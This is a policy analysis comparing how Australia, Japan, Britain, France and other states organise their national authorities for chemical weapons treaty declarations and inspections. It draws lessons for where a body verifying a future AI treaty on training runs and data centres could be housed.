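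ASNO had to find relevant sites before it could declare them. According to its *Status of CWC implementation in Australia*, it has surveyed more than 3,000 companies and other organisations since 1995, and about 150 of them, or one in twenty, have had relevant facilities. A government compiling a register of AI chips should probably expect to contact many organisations that have none to register.

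The table combines ASNO's figures for 30 June 2024 with the thresholds in its guide *Inspection Information for Producers and Users of Chemicals*. The guide is undated but old, as shown by its request that plants have a fax machine ready.

| Type of site | Needs a permit from, or must notify, ASNO | OPCW can inspect | Declarable sites | OPCW inspections since 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Any amount | 100 grams | 1 | 12 |
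| Schedule 2 (most chemicals) | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 6 | 7 |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 1 | 8 |
| Other organic chemicals | 30 or 200 tonnes, depending on the chemical | 200 tonnes | 27 | 45 |

The single Schedule 1 site belongs to the government's own defence scientists, and inspectors have visited it about once every two years. For most other sites, ASNO's rules apply well below the threshold for OPCW inspection, so the office knows about a growing plant before it reaches that threshold. That margin would be hard to copy for AI hardware, because a permit threshold ten times lower than the 16-chip limit Scher and colleagues propose would apply to anyone with two chips.

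ASNO's *Annual Report 2023–24* describes one cycle of declarations and inspections, which ran from September 2023 to May 2024. In September and October the office told the OPCW what eight facilities expected to do with scheduled chemicals in 2024, and in March it declared what 35 facilities had done in 2023. It compiled these figures from permit holders, who report twice a year, and from producers of other organic chemicals, who report once. Importers also report. In December 2024 the government allowed ASNO to issue import permits for less than a year so that it could align them with the importers' reports, according to the Federal Register of Legislation's *Explanatory Statement* (2024).

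The OPCW then chose four of the 35 sites. Between 13 and 23 May 2024 its inspectors visited a Schedule 2 plant in Victoria and three producers of other organic chemicals in Victoria and Western Australia. Australia accepts up to four such visits in a row.

ASNO's guide sets out the usual procedure for an inspection. The office gets about five days' notice, tells the plant immediately and passes on the inspectors' names and nationalities. Two ASNO officials normally act as escorts. They visit the plant to help it prepare, then meet the inspectors at the airport, where they read the inspection mandate and check that the team has brought only approved equipment, such as a camera and a tape measure. At the plant, the company gives a briefing and a tour, which together last no more than three hours. The inspectors look at equipment and records, and an ASNO official sits in on every interview.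 If the inspectors ask for something commercially sensitive, the escorts negotiate another way for the company to show that it is complying.

The inspection can take up to 96 hours at a Schedule 2 plant and up to 24 hours at the less sensitive ones. At the end, the inspection team leader and an ASNO official sign a report of preliminary findings, and the inspectors return or destroy their copies of the company's documents. A final report follows within ten days of the inspection, and Australia has until day 60 to comment on it. In May 2024 the inspectors confirmed the declarations at all four plants.

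International inspections are a small part of ASNO's work. In the same year, it made 24 outreach visits to chemical permit holders, six times the number of OPCW inspections. One of its seven sections handles the chemical convention, and four handle nuclear matters. The office regulates about 300 permit holders across both fields.

This arrangement does well on legal reach and diplomatic accountability. An official who signs the findings for Australia works for the director who issued the plant's permit, so if the OPCW finds an error, the same office can get it corrected. Like the Commerce Department, ASNO has the difficulty of policing companies while protecting their secrets.

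### How independent the director is

In September 2026 the government advertised for a new head. DFAT's *Director General, Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office* describes the job as running a domestic regulator while fulfilling "the role of national authority for Australia's non-proliferation treaties". The director is to act "with a high degree of regulatory independence", but also in accordance with a Statement of Expectations from the foreign minister. The Governor-General, acting on ministers' advice, appoints the director for up to five years and can extend the appointment, which gives a director who hopes for an extension some reason to stay on good terms with the government.

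The foreign minister, Penny Wong, had sent the latest of these statements in February. In the covering letter to her *Statement of Expectations* (2026), she asked the office to contribute to the government's productivity objective, including by "proactively reducing unnecessary regulatory burden". The director replied eight days later in ASNO's *Statement of Intent* (2026), promising a proportionate approach based on risk. The letters are about the office's general approach rather than any company's permit, and a small importer of industrial chemicals might well benefit. But AI developers and data-centre owners would have far more to gain from lighter rules. They could lobby a minister for a more lenient statement without asking for a favour in a particular case.

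The ministry also controls much of what the office needs day to day. ASNO is funded as a division of DFAT, and its financial statements and staffing information appear in DFAT's annual report. It has been working with the ministry's information technology division on a new chemical database. ASNO's 2020–21 report listed the database as a key challenge, and it was still unfinished three years later. Such a delay is tolerable when 35 sites report once or twice a year, but it would not be for an AI authority that needed current data from computing sites.

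The director has two protections against pressure from the ministry. The three acts give their powers directly to the director, though the minister delegates some others, and the office sends Parliament a separate report each year. International inspectors also check the results. The IAEA has concluded every year since 2000 that all of Australia's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. This is good evidence that the declarations are accurate, but weaker evidence that the director would refuse an improper request, because a minister has few reasons to make one in a country with one research reactor and some uranium mines.

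### The submarine programme

The government's plan to buy nuclear-powered submarines is a harder test. Under AUKUS, its partnership with the United Kingdom and the United States, Australia will operate submarines that carry conventional arms but have reactors fuelled by highly enriched uranium, which can also be used in weapons. Article 14 of its safeguards agreement allows Australia, as a state without nuclear weapons, to make a special arrangement with the IAEA for nuclear material used in a military activity that the agreement doesn't forbid, such as propulsion. The arrangement must let the agency confirm that no material is missing while keeping the reactor design secret.

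ASNO has led the government's talks with the IAEA since May 2023, and they were still going on two years later, according to the UK Government's *Australia's naval nuclear propulsion* (2025). ASNO also advises the programme on design, writes the permits it will need, and will enforce them. It is therefore regulating the programme while negotiating how international inspectors will check it, on behalf of a government that badly wants the programme to succeed.

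Wong has promoted the submarines in public, and one of her ambassadors has the job of promoting them abroad. Wong appointed Rachel Moseley as ambassador for arms control in October 2026, with duties that included advocating Australia's commitment to the highest non-proliferation standards for the programme, according to Xinhua's *Australia appoints new ambassador for arms control, counter-proliferation* (2026). Moseley came from a different branch of DFAT, so the advocate and the regulator are separate people, but both answer to Wong.

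That is still better than putting the regulator inside the defence ministry. The submarine programme's safety regulator is an independent statutory authority, but its head reports to the defence minister, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Australian Naval Nuclear Power Safety Regulator* (2026), and its staff include members of the armed forces. The foreign minister does not run the submarines and would have to explain any breach to the IAEA. Her interest in the country's reputation gives her a reason to support a strict regulator, even when a cabinet colleague complains.

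The IAEA reported that it carried out its planned activities on early visits to the future construction yard at Osborne in May 2023 and the naval base HMAS Stirling in June 2024. In 2023 it made eight visits across Australia under the Additional Protocol, compared with the usual two or three. But the yard held no nuclear material at the time, so ASNO has not yet faced a dispute about access to a working naval reactor. A firm national regulator also cannot fix the treaty itself. *Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (Rauf, 2025) argues that submarine programmes expose loopholes in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the standard safeguards agreement.

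Governments would almost certainly ask for an exception like Article 14 in an AI treaty, to cover military data centres. If the national authority both negotiated and policed that exception, other states would have to trust that it hadn't shaped the terms to make its own job easier. It would be better for the ministry's diplomats to negotiate the exception and for the statutory director to publish an opinion on whether inspectors could still detect a banned training run.

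### Whether AI could become a fourth post

The legal step would be simple, because Australia has taken it twice already. Parliament would pass an act for the AI treaty that creates a director's post, and the government would appoint the Director General of ASNO to it. The director would have direct access to the foreign minister, and ASNO's staff are already used to protecting secrets during inspections.

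Those staff are also used to moving fast. The IAEA can make random inspections at Australia's research reactor at Lucas Heights, near Sydney, and the laboratories near it with three hours' notice. It inspected the reactor and the laboratories in August 2023, and the laboratories again in March 2024. Inspectors already on the reactor's site can ask to see any building there within two hours. A banned run at a large data centre could take little more than a day, so the nuclear side of ASNO works much closer to the speed an AI treaty needs than the chemical side does.

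The office lacks people who understand AI. Its staff include scientists, engineers and mathematicians, and the skills used to check a plant's declared tonnage against its production logs would help in checking a training run against an electricity bill. But none of the office's seven sections covers computing. Its workload would also grow. Australia has about 160 data centres and another 90 in development, according to *AI needs trust* (2026), an article from the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank. Many may hold few AI chips, but ASNO would have to find out which, while also preparing for the submarines.

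The obvious source of expertise is Australia's AI Safety Institute, which appears to sit with the industry department, since that department announced it. The government has given it A$29.9 million over four years. It is an advisory body, and no AI-specific regulation gives it powers. It has contacts inside the leading companies, and Anthropic has agreed to joint safety evaluations with it. ASNO would need the institute's specialists to judge estimates of training operations, read training code alongside inspectors, and distinguish a developer's real secrets from information that inspectors are entitled to see.

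ASNO already borrows expertise in this way for the test ban. Geoscience Australia, the national geological agency, runs some of the country's monitoring stations and analyses suspicious seismic events for ASNO under a five-year agreement signed in November 2023. A similar agreement with the AI Safety Institute could work, but companies would have more reason to be wary of it than of seismic monitoring. A developer that opens its models to the institute voluntarily may become more guarded if the same engineers return as escorts for ASNO, which can prosecute it. The institute could reduce that worry by keeping separate teams for voluntary tests and treaty work, although A$7.5 million a year will not pay for many duplicate specialists.

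The Lowy Institute's article of 28 September 2026 proposes that Australia specialise in AI verification. Because the country has no frontier developers, it has no company to favour and little use for a rival's secrets. The article concedes that Australia's alliance with the United States would keep China from seeing it as neutral, but argues that it could still contribute credibly to a multilateral body. In 1996, when a single state could block the test ban treaty in the negotiations, Australia rescued it by taking the text to the UN General Assembly. Australia now hosts 21 of the treaty's monitoring facilities. The article recommends that the government fund a research programme planned jointly by ASNO and the AI Safety Institute. The programme could use working data centres to test, for example, whether patterns of electricity use reveal that a site is training a model.

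The article stops short of recommending ASNO as the verifier of an AI treaty, and notes that nothing currently connects the office to the institute. A joint programme would connect them cheaply before a treaty exists and give ASNO's staff some practice in data centres. But Australia has no frontier developer, so staff would still have to go abroad to learn what such a company's training code looks like.

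## Japan: an industry ministry with a technical institute for inspections

The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which administers Japan's chemical weapons law, has its own technical institute. Australia's treaty office, by contrast, would have to borrow specialists from an institute that appears to answer to a different minister if it took on AI. METI licenses the most dangerous chemicals and compiles the industrial declarations. Its National Institute of Technology and Evaluation (NITE), which works on product safety and chemical risks, helps escort the OPCW's inspectors and also inspects licensed firms itself. The foreign ministry represents Japan in The Hague.

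### Who answers for what

The OPCW lists a division of the foreign ministry as Japan's contact. But *To support national implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a METI website for officials in developing countries, describes the national authority as "a cooperative entity" of the foreign, industry and defence ministries. By that description, no single minister is responsible for all of the authority's work.

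The foreign ministry mostly handles diplomacy. *The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2025) lists speeches, visits by the OPCW's directors and a joint event with the United States at the OPCW's Executive Council. The ministry also works with the Cabinet Office on the chemical weapons that Japan's army abandoned in China.

METI, the industry ministry, does not control one military site, the Ground Self-Defense Force's Chemical School, where the state may make up to ten kilograms of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research on protection. The *Act on Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and Control of Specific Chemicals* (1995, English text from Japanese Law Translation) lets the head of the government body responsible for the school appoint the escorts for inspections there. An AI treaty could treat military data centres the same way, but METI would then know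 nothing about some of the country's most sensitive computing sites.

Japan's parliament passed the law on 5 April 1995, 16 days after the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin on the Tokyo subway. Some controls took effect a month later, and the rules on challenge inspections took effect with the convention on 29 April 1997. The American rules for industry came much later.

### From a plant's report to an inspection

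Every plant above a set threshold reports separately, even if several belong to one company. Reports on the coming year's plans are due by the end of September, and reports on the past year's activity by the end of February. A METI regional bureau checks the figures, then the Tokyo office checks them again and accepts them. Importers and exporters report directly to Tokyo. In the latest rounds, METI received 74 reports of plans for 2026 and 550 of activity in 2024, according to its briefing on how the law is working, *化学兵器禁止法の施行状況と動向* (2026).

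METI adds up national totals for production and trade and declares them to the OPCW, along with figures for individual plants. It also does some diplomacy. In 2025 its officials attended meetings of national authorities in India and the Netherlands, and part of their work abroad was to resolve mismatches between two countries' trade figures. The officials who had checked a company's report could therefore explain it to the other government.

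NITE's main work begins when the OPCW announces an inspection. Japan has one hour to acknowledge the notice, according to METI's summary of the inspection rules, *化学兵器禁止条約に基づく査察の概要*. METI then alerts the plant, and staff from METI and NITE visit to help it prepare, as ASNO staff do in Australia.

METI's *ＯＰＣＷ国際検査対応マニュアル* (2019) describes how an OPCW inspection works at plants that make organic chemicals. About four inspectors arrive with two interpreters and several escorts from METI and NITE. Some inspectors may look at the plant while others check its records. They usually pick two or three months at random and trace the declared output back to daily logs or other source documents. The escorts and the company can then ask for corrections to the draft report.

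The OPCW carried out 17 inspections in Japan in 2025. One was the first in six years to include chemical analysis, and NITE's chemical centre ran its own analysis for comparison. If the inspectors' equipment had wrongly detected a banned chemical, Japan could have shown the inspectors a second result. The ministry that hosts an AI authority would need a similar ability, such as calculating the number of operations in a training run from the same logs the inspectors use.

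Foreign ministry officials do not have to attend these routine inspections. A cabinet order, Japanese Law Translation's *化学兵器の禁止及び特定物質の規制等に関する法律施行令* (1995), requires one to join the escorts only for a challenge inspection. This is a sensible use of diplomats, but unless the ministries had practised together, the official could be visiting a chemical plant for the first time during an international dispute.

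### NITE acts on the minister's instructions

The act requires a METI official to be present at an ordinary inspection and allows METI's minister to send NITE as well when the minister "finds it necessary". NITE's *On-Site Inspection* describes a larger role, calling the institute "the main member of the Inspected State Party" during OPCW visits.

The institute's domestic inspections work in the same way. The minister can send NITE to the premises of anyone licensed to make or use Schedule 1 chemicals, where its staff can examine records, ask questions and take samples. The minister tells NITE where to go, and NITE must report what it finds to the minister. The minister can also give NITE orders about the work and hears complaints about the samples it takes. NITE therefore can't open an inspection on its own initiative, even if its staff are suspicious. If METI preferred to leave a company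 alone, the act would not let NITE inspect it anyway.

This dependence has some advantages. NITE's specialists can use the ministry's legal powers without having to run a licensing system or prosecute anyone, and companies know which minister is responsible for the specialists' work. Under the act, the domestic inspection powers are also not for criminal investigations, which should reassure companies.

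A company that obstructs an inspection, lies to inspectors or fails to submit a required report faces a fine of only up to 300,000 yen, or roughly $2,000. Manufacturing a Schedule 1 chemical without a licence can lead to three years in prison, but most of the companies that the OPCW visits make much less dangerous products. A chemical company may fear the ministry's displeasure more than the fine. These fines, like the American ones, would be far too low for an AI developer, and an AI law would also need to include the power to stop a banned training run.

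### What METI and NITE know about companies

An industry ministry's main advantage is its everyday contact with the companies. METI also controls exports and imports of the listed chemicals, so it can compare a plant's figures with its trade. NITE inspects manufacturers under a separate law on new chemicals. This keeps its staff familiar with ordinary plants between OPCW visits, which makes it easier for them to judge whether a piece of equipment is unusual.

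That knowledge helps protect secrets. METI's manual describes a company that refused to answer questions about an ordinary stainless-steel reactor because it considered the answers a trade secret. The inspectors became suspicious and examined everything in detail, so the visit took several times as long as usual. An escort who knows the industry can warn a company against treating common equipment as secret. In a data centre, an escort might advise the owner to disclose the number of chips, which inspectors could estimate from the power supply anyway, and to concentrate on protecting the training code.

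METI also gives companies reasons to cooperate. Its *化学物質取扱事業者のためのＱ＆Ａ* (2020), a guide for firms, tells them they can cover secret equipment and black out parts of their records. They can correct minor mistakes in old reports without a fine. NITE's staff have the same duty of confidentiality as civil servants, and the government does not publish inspection results or even the fact that an inspection took place.

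According to METI, Japan received about 380 inspections in the 28 years to the end of 2025, all without problems. This is good evidence that the ministry and the institute can prepare companies and host inspectors reliably. It is weaker evidence that they would catch a company hiding a violation, because the ministry is describing its own work and most of the plants had no reason to cheat.

This system would have missed Aum Shinrikyo, which made its sarin in its own secret plant and would have been very unlikely to report it to METI. An industry ministry knows the firms that deal with it, but needs help from the police to find the others. The Japanese act requires METI to tell the National Public Safety Commission, which oversees the police, about every licence for Schedule 1 chemicals. An AI authority in an industry ministry would need a similar link to whoever searches for undeclared chips.

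### The nuclear safety agency inside METI

Like the American Commerce Department, METI must also help industry grow, which could make it reluctant to enforce a treaty strictly. Its stated principle is to apply the chemical weapons law rigorously "without placing unnecessary burdens on industries". In an earlier briefing, *化学兵器禁止法の施行状況と動向について* (2021), METI reported that it had urged the OPCW to review its checks on industry to reduce the load on Japanese chemical companies. Each inspection took about two weeks, including preparation, so the request was reasonable. But another government might wonder how thoroughly the same office would look for mistakes by Japanese companies.

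METI's record on nuclear power is more worrying. Until 2012 the ministry both promoted nuclear power and housed the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which regulated it. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Three months later the ruling party was calling for NISA to be separated from the ministry, according to The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011).

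Parliament appointed an inquiry, the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (NAIIC), whose ten members held 900 hours of hearings. The commission concluded that the relationship between NISA and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), amounted to "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control, as Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reported. It found that NISA and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its electricity. TEPCO prepared no protection, and NISA knew this but gave it no specific instructions to prepare any. The commission also criticised the decision to place NISA in a ministry that promoted nuclear power.

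In June 2012, shortly before the commission published its report, parliament passed a law to replace NISA. A planning document on the website of its successor, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, said the safety agency must be free from pressure, especially from organisations that promote or use nuclear power. The authority opened that September, attached to the environment ministry and controlled by five commissioners whom the prime minister appoints with parliament's consent. The law also restricted the return of the authority's staff to ministries that promote nuclear power, with exceptions in the first five years. Under the old system, an official who was strict with a power company might later have needed a job in the part of METI that supported the company.

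*Lessons From Fukushima*, a comparison of four investigations of the disaster, doubted whether officials had begun to put the public's interests before those of the power companies. It appeared while the reforms were still under way. In November 2024 the authority refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because there might be an active fault beneath it. This was its first refusal under the new safety rules, and it suggests the separation had some effect.

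### Whether declarations carry the same risk

METI's chemical office has a much narrower job than NISA had. It mainly adds up tonnages, which OPCW inspectors can trace back to a plant's own logs. NISA had to decide how large a tsunami a company should prepare for, a difficult judgement that could cost the company a lot of money. Correcting a chemical declaration usually costs little, so companies have less reason to put pressure on the ministry.

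Japan has kept the chemical office in METI, although the ministry has moved it from the manufacturing bureau, where it was in 2021, to the industrial safety group. The move separates the office somewhat from the officials who support manufacturers, but both still report to the same minister.

For nuclear declarations, by contrast, Japan uses an independent regulator. In April 2013, the Nuclear Regulation Authority took over safeguards work with the International Atomic Energy Agency from the science ministry, which also promoted nuclear research. The change brought safety, security and safeguards together in one body and was not a response to false declarations. Still, it shows that an independent regulator can take on a treaty's accounting work if a government wants to separate that work from promotion.

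Under an AI treaty, checking declarations would be much closer to safety licensing. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a training run of 9.5 × 10²³ operations would be legal with approval. If a company estimated that figure but the true total was 10% higher, at 1.045 × 10²⁴, the run would be illegal. The official checking the estimate would therefore be deciding whether an expensive project could go ahead.

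METI would also have a financial interest in some of these projects. Its GENIAC programme has subsidised computing power for Japanese companies that train their own models, and the ministry has put more than a trillion yen into the chipmaker Rapidus. A METI official could be checking the declaration of a training run that METI had helped to pay for. The argument that declarations are a narrow task works well for chemicals but not for AI.

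### Britain's authority and its changing departments

The government may want to move the authority if its host proves too close to industry, and Britain's experience suggests that this can be fairly easy. *The UK Chemical Weapons Convention National Authority*, from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, describes a single office that handles declarations, licences and inspections, including those at defence sites.

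The UK's authority is in the energy department, as the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* confirms. It has changed departments at least three times since 2007, mainly because governments kept reorganising the ministries around it. An early report, the UK government's *Annual Report on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act 1996*, has a foreword by Lord Truscott, then an energy minister in the Department of Trade and Industry. The Department of Energy & Climate Change published the report for 2009, *Annual Report on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act 1996* (2010). The authority was in the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy by the time of that department's *Annual Report for 2021 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, and was in its present department a year later.

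The latest move did not change its duties, which the 2021 report and the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2022 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* describe in almost the same words. The British act made this easier by giving powers to "the Secretary of State", a title that covers the heads of most large departments. The reports are weaker evidence about the quality of the work, because the departments wrote them about themselves and the list of duties would stay the same even if an experienced inspector left.

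Moving Japan's chemical office would take more legal work, because the act names METI's minister in nearly every important clause. A government unsure where to put an AI authority would do better to copy the British wording, so it could change the host later without rewriting the inspection powers.

### Japan's AI safety institute in NITE's role

Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under METI that also works on cybersecurity. The institute therefore started in much the same position as NITE. If METI hosted an AI authority, one minister could be responsible for both the declarations and the engineers who help check them.

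The institute could not do NITE's job without a new law, because it has no power to enter a data centre. It has mainly published guidance on testing AI systems. Japan's main AI law, passed in 2025, sets no penalties for companies. Parliament could adapt the clauses that let METI's minister send NITE into chemical plants. It could also give the institute's staff, including any on loan from companies, the same duty of confidentiality as NITE's staff.

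The AI institute's staff would also need practice, because they do not routinely visit data centres as NITE's inspectors visit chemical manufacturers under other laws. METI could start with voluntary visits before any treaty took effect, so that the staff and the company could practise checking a completed training run without exposing the company's code.

The institute should have more independence from the minister than NITE, which has none. METI would have reasons to avoid awkward questions about companies it subsidises, so the law should let the institute start an inspection on its own initiative. The law should also require the institute to send its findings to METI and the foreign ministry at the same time. Japan's own engineers would then tell the foreign minister about a false declaration before another government complained.

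## France and others: a committee of ministries with its office housed elsewhere

A government that does not want to put one ministry in charge of a treaty can assign it to a committee of several. The committee still needs an office to compile the declarations and meet the inspectors, and an existing ministry usually provides it. The office can be in a different institution from the authority it serves. In Portugal in 2008, the foreign ministry was the national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, while its secretariat worked in a scientific research institute.

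### The board and the secretariat

The OPCW's model decree of 2008 splits the national authority into a board that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. The suggested board has 13 members, ten of them from ministries, the police and customs. The board proposes laws, comments on draft rules and helps write the positions the country takes at the OPCW. The decree leaves blanks for the ministry that chairs the board and the location of the secretariat.

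The secretariat's broadest power is to demand information, which it can do without a vote of the board. The clause is not limited to chemical firms, so the secretariat's staff could question a shipping agent or a warehouse owner. The decree sets no penalty for refusing, so a government would have to include one in the law that implements the treaty. In an AI treaty, the same clause would cover electricity suppliers and chip dealers, who may know about an undeclared large computing site.

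The secretariat also keeps a register of regulated activities, and an optional clause lets it issue licences. If it suspects a crime, it works with the police and prosecutors. The decree requires all other relevant government bodies to support the secretariat.

The board appoints the secretariat's coordinator and can give the secretariat orders. The government chooses whether the board decides by simple majority or by consensus. Consensus would give each of the 13 members a veto, including the representative of the chemical industry's association. Even under majority voting, that person would help supervise the office that checks the association's own members. An AI authority should not give industry a seat like this, because an association of AI developers might represent only a handful of companies. The decree also lets the chair invite outsiders without making them members, which would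 be a safer way to hear from industry.

### How France divides the work

France has a committee, but it does little of the daily work. The French government's *Code de la défense, partie réglementaire* (2023), which reproduces the rules as they stood in December 2012, sets up an inter-ministerial committee of 11 ministers under the prime minister. Its secretariat is the general secretariat for national defence, an office that serves the prime minister. This secretariat has only administrative functions, according to the OPCW's notes, and five ministers do the rest of the work.

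| Minister | Responsible for | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign affairs | Contact with the OPCW, as the national authority | Signs agreements, sends declarations, forwards inspection notices and questions |
| Industry | Civilian sites | Compiles declarations, drafts facility agreements, advises firms, escorts inspectors |
| Defence | Its own sites | Compiles declarations, drafts facility agreements, escorts inspectors |
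| Interior | Old chemical munitions | Stores and declares them, escorts inspectors at the stores |
| Customs | Imports and exports | Applies the treaty's trade rules |

A civilian plant's figures go to the industry minister, then the foreign minister, then The Hague. The foreign minister's listed duties do not include a power to reject or correct another minister's figures. The American State Department can at least refuse to approve the Commerce Department's rules for firms. A French foreign minister who doubted a declaration would have to persuade a colleague or go to the prime minister.

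But the code makes one minister responsible for each kind of site, which is clearer than Japan's "cooperative entity" of three ministries. It also has a rule for mixed sites. If a civilian plant does classified defence work, the industry ministry organises the escort team and the defence ministry adds a representative. An AI treaty would often need this rule, since the armed forces may be customers of a commercial data centre.

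The committee mostly sets general principles, such as how to decide which ministry escorts inspectors when a site falls under several ministers, and studies the lessons of past inspections. It does not vote on what inspectors may see. During a challenge inspection, the head of the escort team can grant or refuse certain requests for extra access in writing, without giving reasons, and can change the decision at any time. Afterwards, the head of the team lists every request the inspectors made and the response to each, and signs the list with the company. The list would be useful evidence if another state later complained of obstruction.

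When a state that requests a challenge inspection asks to send an observer, the code requires the foreign minister to get the agreement of the other responsible ministers before replying. If they can't agree, the prime minister decides. Such disputes could arise quickly, because a challenge inspection can begin with as little as 36 hours' notice, according to a factsheet by IRSN (2013), France's institute for radiation protection and nuclear safety. The government has therefore set out each participant's role in advance in a circular.

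Other decisions need the agreement of several ministers. To import a Schedule 1 chemical, a company needs an authorisation from the customs minister, who must first get favourable opinions from the defence, interior, foreign and industry ministers. That is reasonable for small quantities of potential weapons. If five ministries had to approve every shipment of AI chips, they would either delay ordinary trade or approve applications without reading them.

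In an emergency, the industry minister alone can suspend a plant's authorisation for Schedule 1 chemicals and have them moved elsewhere at the owner's expense. An AI law could give one minister a similar emergency power over a training run, with the committee reviewing the decision afterwards.

### The technical office moves to the armed forces

More recent documents suggest that the division between ministers has lasted. The OPCW lists the foreign ministry as France's national authority, and the French government's *Arrêté du 27/02/25* (2025) still places civilian plants under the industry minister and traders under the customs minister. But the order changed who supplies the technical expertise.

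For years the industry ministry relied on IRSN to identify the sites that the treaty covered and to provide advice, under an agreement described in IRSN's *Prévenir le risque de détournement de produits et d'installations chimiques* (2017). In 2024 France passed a law merging IRSN with the nuclear safety authority, as part of a plan to revive nuclear power. The institute's defence and security experts moved to the armed forces ministry instead, taking the chemical work with them. The 2025 order replaced IRSN with their new directorate in the rules on declarations, authorisations, routine inspections and challenge inspections.

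The order gives the nuclear reform as its only reason and mentions no problem with the chemical work. As in Britain, a reorganisation with other aims moved the office. The result is odd because the industry minister remains responsible for civilian chemical plants but now depends on experts who work for the armed forces. The OPCW's list of delegates for November 2025 shows the same imbalance. Of France's 16 delegates, seven worked for the armed forces ministry and none for the industry ministry. A list of conference delegates is a poor guide to who visits plants, but the seven included the head of the office that implements the convention.

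An AI developer would probably care more than a maker of industrial chemicals about who employs the experts, because armed forces want to use advanced models themselves. A foreign company might refuse to show its training code to defence staff, even if they came on the industry minister's behalf. Naming the responsible minister in law would not prevent this, so the law should also specify which body employs the experts and whom they may tell about what they see.

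### Offices in defence, health and research

Other governments have put the secretariat in a range of ministries. In 2008, according to the OPCW, Spain's was in the department for industry and energy, Bolivia's in the defence ministry and Panama's in the health ministry. These arrangements may have changed since. Bolivia, Panama and Portugal sent only staff from their diplomatic missions to the 2025 conference, so the OPCW's attendance list does not show who does the work at home.

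An office in an industry ministry has the same advantages and conflicts of interest as Japan's METI. A defence ministry may have people who know about chemical weapons, and in a country with few chemical plants that can matter more than knowing the companies. Health officials know about poisons, but they would need help from customs and the ports to track chemicals in transit. For AI, Panama's choice suggests that a state with little to inspect can put the office in almost any ministry, as long as its staff can get help from other departments.

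Algeria runs its committee from the defence ministry. The executive secretary and two other members attended the 2025 conference, but the ambassador led the delegation. The committee gives civilian ministries a say, but companies would deal with defence officials in its office.

Two other states did without a separate staff. Burkina Faso formed its secretariat from representatives of the ministries on the board. Belarus had no secretariat, but its national authority had an attached commission of experts from the agencies concerned. Both arrangements are cheap and bring in knowledge from across government, but the members probably have other jobs, and their own ministries decide how much time they can spare. Burkina Faso sent a permanent secretary of its national authority to The Hague in 2025, so it now has at least one official with a dedicated post.

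Portugal's arrangement is the most interesting one for AI because the research institute both ran the secretariat and gave the foreign ministry scientific and technical support. A government could similarly make its foreign ministry the authority for an AI treaty and put the secretariat in its AI safety institute. If the government adopted the model decree's powers, the institute could demand information from companies, which few such institutes can do today. The foreign minister would have engineers who worked on the treaty every day and would not have to borrow them from another department after a dispute began.

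The institute would have to change a good deal, though. Researchers who now test models with companies' consent would have to send those companies binding demands and keep registers. If the institute answered to the foreign minister for the treaty and to a science or industry minister for everything else, the second minister would probably control its budget and could move its best engineers to other projects.

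### India and hosts at the centre of government

A government can also put the office close to its leader. The Philippines has done this with the Office of the Executive Secretary, which serves the president. A presidential staff officer also works in the authority's secretariat.

India is a less certain example. Its national authority is usually associated with the Cabinet Secretariat, which coordinates the central government's ministries. But the sections of India's *The Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* that create the authority place it under the "control of the Central Government", which appoints its chairperson and directors. They do not name a ministry, so the government could probably move the authority without asking parliament to change the law.

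The act gives the authority broader powers than most foreign or industry ministries have. The authority can inspect plants, demand information from anyone and negotiate what inspectors may see. Its written directions bind "any person, officer or authority", including companies and other government departments. It can close a company that handles the listed chemicals or have its electricity cut off. For AI, cutting the power to a data centre may be the fastest way to stop a banned training run.

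India's act also departs from the usual arrangement by making the committee optional. The government may appoint one to oversee the authority and use most of the government's own powers under the act. The authority can therefore do its daily work without waiting for ministries to meet. An AI authority could also start without a committee and add one later if ministries complained that it was ignoring them.

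An office at the centre of government can settle disputes between ministries quickly and has no industry of its own to promote. It may also be well staffed. According to the record of a hearing at the Assemblée nationale, the French secretariat that houses the chemical committee's office had about 1,300 staff before the 2024 Olympics, and a little under half of them worked for the national cybersecurity agency. Cybersecurity engineers would be more useful to an AI authority than most diplomats.

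But the same secretariat also plans for terrorist attacks, protects defence secrets and follows international crises. A treaty office there would compete with emergencies for the leaders' attention, and it would have less everyday contact with companies than an industry ministry does. The bigger risk is that if the prime minister wanted a national AI company to succeed, nobody more senior could protect an official who questioned the company's declaration. India's act lets the government refuse inspections of chemical weapons production facilities to protect the country's economic interests, as well as on the national security ground that the American act allows. An AI law with the same economic ground would give that prime minister a legal way to keep inspectors out.

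### Late declarations, missing laws and staff turnover

The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention National Implementation Framework* (2019) gives advice without reporting how individual authorities perform, so it does not show which kind of host sends its declarations on time, keeps its staff and gets its laws passed. The advice does suggest where some authorities have had trouble. It tells governments to give authorities enough money and staff, hold regular meetings between the bodies involved, write down who does what, set up procedures for passing on knowledge, and notify the OPCW when their contact person changes. Any host could neglect these things, but a committee depends more than a single ministry on regular meetings and a clear written division of work.

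Comparing host ministries by how often declarations are late could also be misleading. A poor country with hardly any chemical industry may have a tiny office in its foreign ministry, while a country with hundreds of plants may have a larger one in its industry ministry. If the tiny office were late more often, the reason might be a lack of money rather than the choice of ministry. A fair comparison would need countries with similar wealth and industries.

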